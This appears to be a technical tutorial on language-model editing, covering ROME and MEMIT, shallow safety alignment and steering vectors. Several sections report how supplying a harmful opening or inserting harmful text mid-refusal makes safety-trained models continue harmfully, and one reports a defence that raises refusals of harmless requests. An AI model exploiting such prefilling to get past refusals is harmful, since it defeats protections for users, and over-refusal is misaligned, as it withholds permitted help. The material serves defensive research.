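# Steering vectors and representation-level objectives in model editing

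## What is a model edit, and where can its target be set?

A model edit is a targeted change to a trained language model's behaviour or knowledge without full retraining. Researchers use edits to correct facts, strengthen a model's refusal of harmful requests and remove knowledge. Most edits have a token-level target, meaning that someone specifies text the model should or should not produce, and an algorithm changes the model until that text becomes likely or unlikely. A representation-level objective instead specifies what the numbers inside the model should be, or how they should move, while the model processes text. Such objectives often use a steering vector, a direction that one adds to those internal numbers to change behaviour. One example is the average difference between a model's internal numbers when it refuses and when it complies.

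Both kinds of target can lead to the same kind of change in the model, so they are easy to confuse. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and sends it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and layers pass information to each other only through it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position, either the residual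 stream itself or the output of one part of the layer. Papers on editing often call this a "hidden state".

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, copying from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. In GPT-style models information flows only forwards, so nothing that comes after a token can affect the activations at that token. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Call that second matrix $W$, its input $k$ and its output $m$, so that $m = Wk$. With $h$ for the stream and $a$ for the attention output, layer $l$ computes

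$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l.$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an interpretation of the MLP block as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second returns the associated content. The editing methods below take this interpretation more or less literally, with $k$ as the key and $m$ as the stored value.

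After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. A token-level target is usually this loss, computed on words the editor has chosen.

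### What a good edit has to do

Suppose a model is edited to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) uses this example to explain the usual tests of an edit. The edit succeeds if the model now gives "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball" after the prompt used for the edit. It has generality if the answer also changes for "What sport does he play professionally?", and specificity if the model still says that Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play basketball. The paper also tests fluency, to catch edits that make the model repeat itself, as in "baseball baseball baseball".

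The same tests also apply to edits that change behaviour. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) edits a model so that it gives a safe answer to a harmful question, such as where to sell stolen art. It then tests other harmful questions and other attack prompts (text added to a question to get past a refusal), because the edit is supposed to spread to them. *DELMAN* (2025), which uses model editing to strengthen refusal, found that an edit for chemical and biological requests also reduced successful attacks in the general-harm and misinformation categories. Spread to other subjects would count as a failure of specificity if the edit were about Michael Jordan. For a refusal edit, specificity means that the model keeps its ordinary abilities, such as reasoning and summarising, and does not begin to refuse harmless requests.

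### Locate, find a vector, rewrite the matrix

The main family of factual editors, called locate-then-edit, goes back to Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One of ROME's test cases changes where the model places the headquarters of Gazi University, from Ankara to Glasgow. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still count locate-then-edit among the mainstream approaches.

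To choose the token position and layer for ROME's edits, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one clean activation at a time. Apart from an expected site just before the answer, the activations that helped most were in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring one at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, and MLP blocks mattered much more than attention at that token position. ROME therefore edits a middle-layer MLP block at the subject's last token.

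It is less clear how much the tracing matters. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between causal localization and editing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, skips the tracing and uses a software library's default layer and the last token of the phrase that describes the action. The location is probably better understood as a setting that works than as the place where a fact is stored.

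Next, the editor computes the key $k$ by running the subject's name through the model behind several short random prefixes, recording the input to $W$ at the name's last token, and averaging. Because later words cannot affect this position, "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" give the same $k$. This plausibly explains much of ROME's generality across rewordings. It also means that the edited $W$ writes the new value regardless of what follows the university's name.

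Then the editor looks for an $m$ that makes the model answer "Glasgow". All weights stay frozen. The editor substitutes a trial vector for the MLP block's output at the chosen position, lets the remaining layers run, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to lower

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P(\text{Glasgow} \mid \text{prefix}_j + \text{prompt}) \;+\; \text{drift penalty}.$$

The drift penalty penalizes differences between the edited and unedited models' predictions after "Gazi University is a", so that the edited model still describes Gazi University as a university. ROME takes at most 20 optimization steps.

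Only now do the weights change. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that maps $k$ to $m$ exactly and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible in the squared-error sense. If the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and $C = KK^\top$, the solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(m - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected by running Wikipedia text through the model. The change has rank one because it is a column times a row. For any input, it adds a multiple of the same vector, $m - Wk$. The multiple depends on how well the input matches the key, so the change behaves like a gated steering vector.

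Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let the memory hold five keys: four copies of $(1,0)$ and one of $(0,1)$. Then $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The new key is $k = (1,1)$, which $W$ currently maps to $(1,1)$, and the editor wants $m = (1,3)$. The residual $m - Wk$ is $(0,2)$, and $C^{-1}k$ is $(0.25, 1)$, whose product with $k$ is 1.25. The update and the new matrix are

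$$\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $\hat W k = (1,3)$, as required. The output for the common key $(1,0)$ moves by only 0.4, while the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ moves by 1.6. An update that ignored $C$ would have moved each output by 1, and the total squared error over the five stored keys would have been 5 instead of 3.2. Even the best update changes the outputs for the old keys, because the new key overlaps with both.

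### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from the *Mass-Editing* paper, handles thousands by giving up the demand for an exact match. For new pairs $(k_i, m_i)$ it chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta k\rVert^2,$$

where the second term, the preservation term, averages over ordinary keys $k$, and $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) sets how strongly the editor protects them. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, the residuals $m_i - Wk_i$ as the columns of $R$, and $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, the answer again comes in one step:

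$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT. In the two-dimensional example, taking $C_0 = C$, the least-squares version moves the output only to about $(1, 2.1)$, just over half the distance to its target. The common key shifts by 0.22 instead of 0.4.

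This shortfall is one reason why MEMIT edits several layers (six in GPT-J). It finds the target for the residual stream at the last of these layers and divides the missing vector among all of them. Liu and colleagues showed how crude this division is in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by measuring the effect that the share written four layers before the last edited layer had at that last layer. The effect's cosine similarity with the intended direction was 0.34, where 1 would mean the same direction. They propose finding the target at the first edited layer instead and letting an ordinary forward pass supply the targets for the rest.

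On CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL almost always succeeded and carried over to 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. The edited model preferred the correct answer for neighbouring subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded every time but lowered the score for neighbouring subjects to 40.4%. With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on success and 88.6% on paraphrases, while ROME scored about 50% on both when it was applied to one fact after another.

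These figures somewhat overstate the editors' success, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, also required the model to write the new answer. For 2,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer open model, the paraphrase score was 97.4% by the older measure and 70.4% by the stricter one. To measure specificity, they followed *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), which proposes comparing the model's behaviour before and after the edit instead of checking it against correct answers. The edited model's top prediction matched the original's only 41.9% of the time.

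### An activation chosen by a word loss

ROME and MEMIT write an activation into the weights, but they are not representation-level methods, because their target is a word. Chen and colleagues compare the activation, $m$, to a label in supervised learning, but $m$ is an intermediate product that gradient descent found by making "Glasgow" likely. Any other vector that made "Glasgow" equally likely would have satisfied that part of the loss just as well.

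Liu and colleagues point out that there are many such vectors, and the choice among them matters. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to MEMIT's search that pushes most entries of the residual towards zero. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the penalty barely changed the average cross-entropy at the chosen vectors, from 0.0152 to 0.0161. But after 2,000 edits, it raised agreement with the original model's top prediction from 41.9% to 70.0%, and slightly raised the strict paraphrase score. So two sets of activations that meet the token-level target about equally well can produce very different models. The penalty works by reducing interference between edits, so this result may be weak evidence about single edits. A preference for sparse vectors also doesn't specify what the activation should represent.

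A representation-level objective sets a target for a model's internal activations. For example, Representation Rerouting, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) uses as a baseline, trains a model so that its activations on harmful inputs become orthogonal (at right angles) to those of the original model. This objective does not specify which words the model should output.

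The editor can therefore choose where to set the target separately from where to make the change. An activation target can be used to train new weights, as in Representation Rerouting, or to compute a vector that is added to the activations each time the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. The editor also chooses the prompts used to compute the target, and an edit with any kind of target can fail because those prompts were too few or too similar.

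| Method | Target stated as | Change made in | Prompts behind the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an answer | Words | Weights | The edit prompt |
| ROME and MEMIT | Words, then converted into an activation | Weights of one or several MLP blocks | The edit prompt behind random prefixes |
| Representation Rerouting | Activations orthogonal to the original ones | Weights | Harmful inputs |
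| Contrast-based weight editing | A contrast between activations | Weights | As few as 25 pairs of prompts |
| Gated steering | A refusal direction | Running activations | Harmful requests from one collection |

The last two rows are recent work on refusal. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) builds its edit from activation contrasts, using only forward passes and no gradient descent towards chosen words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adds its refusal direction only when a detector flags a request. Both the direction and the detector come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, but the defence also reduced successful attacks on HarmBench, a different collection. Testing on a second collection helps show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, and would also be useful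 for a token-level edit.

Published comparisons often change more than one of these things at once. Meng and colleagues moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome twice, once with ROME and once by fine-tuning the attention weights of a late layer. Both models completed the original sentence with Rome. When the prompt became "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the ROME model's answer called it the symbol of Rome, while the fine-tuned model's answer reverted to France and Paris. Both edits had the same token-level target, so the target cannot explain the difference in generality, but they differed in both procedure and location. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* finds that its weight edits transfer across single-turn prompt formats more reliably than activation steering. However, its steering baseline acts at a single layer, and the paper does not compare its edits with fine-tuning,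 so the result cannot show whether edits with an activation target transfer better than edits with a token-level one.

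## Why do edits trained on output tokens break?

A token-level target usually consists of one answer to one prompt, perhaps with a few rewordings. It doesn't specify when the model should not give the new answer, or what the model should do if its response starts differently from the training example. Penalties such as ROME's drift term cover a few of these cases. In the others, edited models can give the new answer to questions it doesn't fit, and models with refusal training often fail to refuse once a response has begun to comply.

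### The new answer to the wrong question

Suppose an editor changes a model's answer to "Who is the founder of Microsoft?" from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. If someone then asks which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the model should name Jobs's college. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that edited models often favour "Steve Jobs" instead, and calls this editing overfit. On such multi-hop questions, which take more than one step of inference, editing with ROME raised the average probability of the edited answer from 0.27% to 41.03% in GPT-J and from 0.27% to 23.32% in GPT-2 XL.

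Their benchmark, EVOKE, has six tasks. Two test recall, with the edit prompt and with paraphrases of it. The other four use questions that mention or imply part of the edited fact but have a different correct answer. Apart from multi-hop questions, these are:

- questions about another property of the same subject, such as "When was Microsoft founded?"
- questions about the same relation for another subject, such as "Who is the founder of Amazon?"
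- questions that follow a statement of the new fact, such as "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?"

Three of the five measures are the average probabilities of the correct answer, the original answer and the edited answer. The Answer Modify Score is the share of cases in which the correct answer is more probable than the original one. The Editing Overfit Score is the share in which the correct answer is more probable than the edited one, so a high score is good despite the name.

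The table gives the average probability of the edited answer in GPT-J on the four tasks where that answer is wrong.

| GPT-J | Multi-hop question | Same subject, other property | Other subject, same relation | After a statement of the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.27% | 0.63% | 0.31% | 4.60% |
| Fine-tuned | 42.51% | 37.5% | 56.46% | 77.43% |
| ROME | 41.03% | 54.15% | 2.51% | 26.13% |
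| MEMIT | 25.80% | 33.45% | 0.95% | 18.30% |

Fine-tuning and ROME have the same token-level target and do about equally badly on multi-hop questions. But fine-tuning also makes the model name Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon, which ROME rarely does. ROME's errors are mostly about Microsoft, the edited subject, as one would expect since its key depends only on the subject's name. On questions about another property of the subject, the correct answer was more probable than the edited one in 80.35% of cases before the ROME edit and in 6.77% after it. So the target permits overly broad associations, and the editing method determines which part of the prompt triggers the new answer.

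The 41% figure understates ROME's performance at inference. The same edits raised the average probability of the correct multi-hop answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, and the correct answer became more probable than the original one in 80.92% of cases, up from 30.66%. The edited model can apparently make some use of the new fact in inference, but the edited answer itself is, on average, more than twice as probable as the correct multi-hop answer.

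Zhang and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting. Limiting how far fine-tuning could move any single weight cut the edited answer's probability on multi-hop questions to 3.28%, but the score on paraphrases fell from 97.73% to 45.44%. Loosening the limit raised the paraphrase score again but also brought back the overfitting. Making many edits at once changed little, probably because each fact still had only one training example. Adding paraphrases of the edit prompt made the overfitting worse, which isn't surprising, since the extra examples all train the model to give the same answer.

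Adding other facts about the same subject, for instance that Microsoft's headquarters is in Redmond, did improve MEMIT's results on all four overfitting tasks, without changing the kind of target. An experiment would therefore be hard to interpret if it gave an activation target richer prompts than the token-level edit. Learn the Inference, the paper's own remedy, also constrains activations, so it belongs with the later comparison of factual edits.

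### "Is" and "is not"

Multi-hop questions are hard for language models in general, so a failure on them might reflect poor reasoning. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used much simpler tests. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Afterwards the model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else. They also reversed the edit, training on "is not English" and testing with "is".

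In a separate test, the model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. The results for MEMIT on Llama are typical. The first three columns of figures show how often the model wrote exactly the edited answer. It should do so in the first column but not in the second or third.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Judges the new fact true |
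|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |

Liu, Xu and colleagues compare edits to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, meaningless changes that make a classifier give a wrong label. An editor also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, so it may find a shortcut that has little to do with meaning. The results fit this account, but how the methods work already explains much of the pattern. "Is" and "is not" come after the subject's name, so they cannot affect the key, only the search for the new value. The loss in that search has the same target word, "English", in both cases, so an edit trained on "is not English" is nearly the same as one trained on "is English".

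The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets is too strong. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama models wrote the edited answer after "is not" in only 4.2% to 8.2% of cases, depending on the method. By a looser measure, the edited answer was more probable than the original one in 76% to 81% of cases on the same tests. So the wrong preference is still there, but the model usually writes something else. The results tables also omit unedited models. If Llama already tends to write "French" after "is not", then some of the failure comes from how the model handles negation and would remain under any kind of target.

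The true/false results are harder to interpret. If an edit only tied the word "English" to Darrieux's name, it is not obvious why the model would start to answer "true", yet the edited Llama models did so for 46% to 77% of the new facts on CounterFact. Qwen did so for only 27% to 37%, although it could write most of the answers. The scores leave out statements that the model already called true before editing, but the test contains no false statements, so an edited model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score. One result on MQuAKE looks like a case of this. Qwen edited with a method called EMMET wrote the new answer in 38.2% of cases but judged it true in 74.1%.

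Many evaluations avoid such questions and also make the basic task easier by using teacher forcing. The evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks whether the model would have predicted each answer token from the correct tokens before it. This hides mistakes the model would have made earlier in its own answer. It also gives credit for easy guesses, since "Institute of Technology" is a good guess after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

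*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* measured how much credit teacher forcing gives a model for answers it would not produce on its own. On 2,000 ZsRE questions, an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses disagreed with the reference answers about two-thirds of the time. Under teacher forcing, the model still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly on those questions, compared with 40.6% on the questions where it agreed. Because the gap is only three percentage points, token accuracy under teacher forcing could easily miss a failed edit.

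An edit can also fail on a partly written answer if its training never covered that state. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) adapted MEMIT to models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. The method searched for the new value while every answer token was still blank. The edits worked for single-token answers, but as answers grew longer, performance fell much more sharply than in left-to-right models of the same size, because the model had to finish answers that were already partly filled in. Including such half-finished answers in the search restored much of the loss. The problem would hardly show up on CounterFact, where about 98% of the edited answers are a single token for these models.

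### Refusal in the first few tokens

Like a factual edit, much of safety training makes a supplied response more probable, in this case a refusal. But safety training changes far more of the model, and refusals are much longer than factual answers, which gives a response many more ways to diverge from the training examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of the response. They call this shallow safety alignment.

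Their tests use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had safety training, began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, produced harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced harmful responses from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which someone declines a request, and people in such text seldom then do what they declined to do. A model could thus pass the usual safety tests even if safety training only made a refusal likely for the first few tokens and left the rest of the response to what the base model had already learned.

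To test whether existing models do this, Qi and colleagues ran the trained and base models over harmful answers to the same instructions and compared their predictions at each token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. So partway through a harmful answer, the trained model predicts much as the base model would. Consistent with this, the trained model's share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half as the researchers supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer.

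They trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, so the examples don't show a model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own responses. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training on how to recover from one.

### Why later tokens teach the model so little

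The data cannot be the whole explanation, because each example refusal contains many tokens and the loss covers all of them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why the later ones have so little effect. It starts with the gradient for a single token. Let $z_j$ be the model's score for token $j$ before the softmax, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct token $y$. Then

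$$L = -\log p = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p).$$

The gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98. The first word of a refusal is unlikely in a base model that tends to comply, so its gradient is nearly 1. If the first few words make the later ones almost certain, the later ones get very little gradient.

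Autoregressive consistency is an idealised version of that last condition. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text $x$ in the set and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

Lyu and colleagues assume that once the text is long enough, the model assigns nearly all probability to one next token at each step, both in refusals and in harmful answers, given the preceding request.

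From this they derive a bound. The matrix of derivatives of the next-token probabilities with respect to the scores is $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ now stands for the whole list of probabilities. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so its squared size $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ (the sum of its squared entries) is at most its trace, $1-\lVert p\rVert^2$. If one token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the trace is below $2\epsilon$. If the scores themselves change with the weights $\theta$ at a rate of at most $C$, then at late positions

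$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.02$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.2, so training can change the late predictions only slowly. For the same reason, late tokens contribute only a small share of the training gradient, both in ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and in a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A longer argument extends the result to many training steps, provided they move the weights only a short distance in total.

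The measured probabilities are much lower than the theory assumes. Lyu and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the factor in the bound is 1, so the bound restricts nothing, because $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is below 1 for any distribution. Since the pull $1-p$ is linear in $p$, an average probability of 0.5 means an average pull of 0.5, however the probabilities vary from token to token. Summed over a long refusal, that pull could outweigh the pull from the first few tokens. The paper says its measurements support a soft version of the assumption, since 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. That reasonably describes the models, but the theorem doesn't cover the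 soft version.

A weaker condition may have the same effect, namely that the base model continues refusals roughly as the training data do, without being certain of any one word. Suppose half of the training refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model already gives each word a probability of 0.5. Every example pulls on the score for "help" with a strength of 0.5, but half pull it up and half pull it down, so the average is zero. The experiments in which a base model completed a refusal opening suggest that this condition is at least partly met. Average probabilities cannot confirm it, though, because they don't show which way the pulls point.

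The same tendency to continue in the current direction also implies that a long refusal offers limited protection. Lyu and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, harmful text in the middle of a refusal led to a harmful continuation more than 75% of the time. Making even a long opening of the response safer would not fix this.

### How far better token-level training goes

Neither failure rules out a better token-level target, and several repairs work fairly well. The most direct repair for refusal is to change the training data. Qi and colleagues train on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This puts refusal words where the model gives them low probability, so the gradient term $1-p$ is large at later positions too. Lyu and colleagues extend the idea to the middle of a reply. For each refusal, they make 32 variants that break off at different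 points and continue with some harmful text. They then select the variant that the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and train the model to refuse from there.

They compared the two kinds of data on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ordinary refusal examples as a baseline. The table shows the share of harmful responses when the reply already contained 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text, at the start or somewhere in a refusal.

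| Extra training | Start, 25 tokens | Start, 100 tokens | Middle, 25 tokens | Middle, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusal after a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from mid-reply | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Adding more of the ordinary data hardly helped, but changing where the refusals occur made a very large difference. Training on harmful starts also carried over considerably to the middle of replies. As usual, the remaining gap depends on what the training covered. Both methods trained with 50 tokens of harmful text and did worse at 100 tokens than at 25. In Gemma-2-9b-it, recovery training did better than the other method on harmful text in mid-reply but worse on harmful starts, where 13.8% to 29.2% of its responses were harmful, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for the other method.

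*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes use of the shallowness. If the first tokens largely determine the rest, a model could use them to make an explicit decision. The paper's model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", then a reply. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward if it writes a reply and its decision on the last turn matches the conversation's known label. The decision seems to control the reply, since forcing it to be "REFUSE" produced a safe reply every time, even before training.

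On five benchmarks of harmful requests spread over several turns, training raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both trained models did worst on MHJ, where 58.5% of Llama's responses and 75.2% of Qwen's were safe. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which seems to understate it. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, another test of over-refusal, they rose from 30.0% for Llama and 15.6% for Qwen to above 54% for both, so some of the added safety probably comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

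Other repairs leave the data unchanged but treat some tokens differently from others in the loss. Qi and colleagues, for example, try to protect refusal during later fine-tuning with an objective that limits changes to the model's predictions for the first few tokens, where harmful fine-tuning does most of its damage. This made refusal more persistent, but it protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it chooses or is required to use that objective.

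In *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) observe that most of the answer in a factual edit needs little training. Once a model has written "Donald", it hardly needs to learn that "Trump" comes next, but cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of both words. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on new facts, the loss on questions that required inference from those facts fell at first, then rose and ended higher than before the edit. Their method, OVERTONE, gives each token its own target, a mixture of the correct token and the model's current predictions with the unlikely tokens removed. If the correct token would not be the most probable one in the mixture, the target is the correct token alone. Training on a token stops once the model is close enough to the target.

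OVERTONE helped most where the original method was weakest. With LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices, edits to Llama 2 scored 23.3% on inferences from the new fact and 30.4% on specificity. OVERTONE raised these scores to 61.2% and 87.2%, while the score on paraphrases fell from 100% to 94.3%. For another fine-tuning method, the inference score rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%. On two-hop questions from MQuAKE, the gains ranged from 5 to 9 percentage points, and the best score was still 48%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the stopping rule, since without it the inference score with LoRA was 26.6%, close to the 23.3% from ordinary training.

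Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, also stop early, but they add a rule about the words that the edit is not supposed to touch. Cross-entropy falls whether the model raises the score of the correct token or lowers the scores of others, and it places no constraint on how the remaining probability is divided. KLOD replaces it with

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

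which reaches zero when the correct token's probability $p$ gets to a chosen threshold $\alpha$, normally 0.85. Until then, the pull on the correct token's score is 1, instead of the shrinking $1-p$ of cross-entropy. After that it is 0.

A second term uses the KL divergence to keep the other tokens' probabilities in their original proportions. Suppose that before an edit to "English", the model gives "French" a probability of 0.80, "German" 0.10, "English" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. If "English" rises to 0.85, the term favours splitting the remaining 0.15 into about 0.126 for "French", 0.016 for "German" and 0.008 for the rest. A third term preserves the predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

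After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, KLOD preserved 44.75% of the model's original predictions on unrelated prompts (specificity), compared with 1.87% for cross-entropy training of the same layer. Nearly all of the gain came from the preservation terms, since the threshold alone gave 2.02%. KLOD scored lower on paraphrases, at 47.37% compared with 55.83%. A higher threshold, with $\alpha$ set to almost 1, raised the paraphrase score to 62.35% but lowered specificity to 19.48%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD improved both scores, to 68.10% on paraphrases and 29.45% on specificity. OVERTONE, which had greatly improved specificity after single edits, scored 1.83% on it in the Llama experiment, so its advantage evidently does not last through thousands of edits.

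Jeong and colleagues computed these reliability and paraphrase scores with teacher forcing, though they report similar behaviour when the model writes its own answers. Even with KLOD, the edits changed more than half of the Llama model's predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts. The main experiments also do not include negated or multi-hop questions. Preserving the relative probabilities of the other words after one prompt does not train the model on what the new fact implies for a different prompt.

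## How is a steering vector made, and what does adding it do?

The repairs in the last section all work on words and their probabilities. To set a target among the activations instead, researchers first need to know how the activations differ when the model shows a certain behaviour. They usually run the model on two sets of text that differ in that behaviour and subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other.

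### A worked example

Suppose someone wants a model to write more formally. They collect pairs of replies to the same questions, one formal and one casual, and run the model on each reply. Each time they record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, such as the last token at layer 15. With $x_i^+$ for the formal reply in pair $i$ and $x_i^-$ for the casual one, the steering vector is

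$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big).$$

This equals the average formal activation minus the average casual one, hence the name difference in means. While the model writes something new, they add a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The later layers then run as usual on the altered activations. The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes the output towards casual writing. One can read the activations at one position and add the vector at another, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) treats these positions as separate choices.

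Here is a version with two pairs and only three dimensions.

| Question | Formal reply | Casual reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train times | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Soup recipe | (−2, 4, 0) | (−2, 2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Average | (1, 3.5, 0.5) | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0) |

The first number depends on the topic, which both replies in a pair share, so it cancels within each pair. The third number differs within the pairs, but in opposite directions, so it cancels in the average. Only the second number is left, so $v = (0, 2, 0)$.

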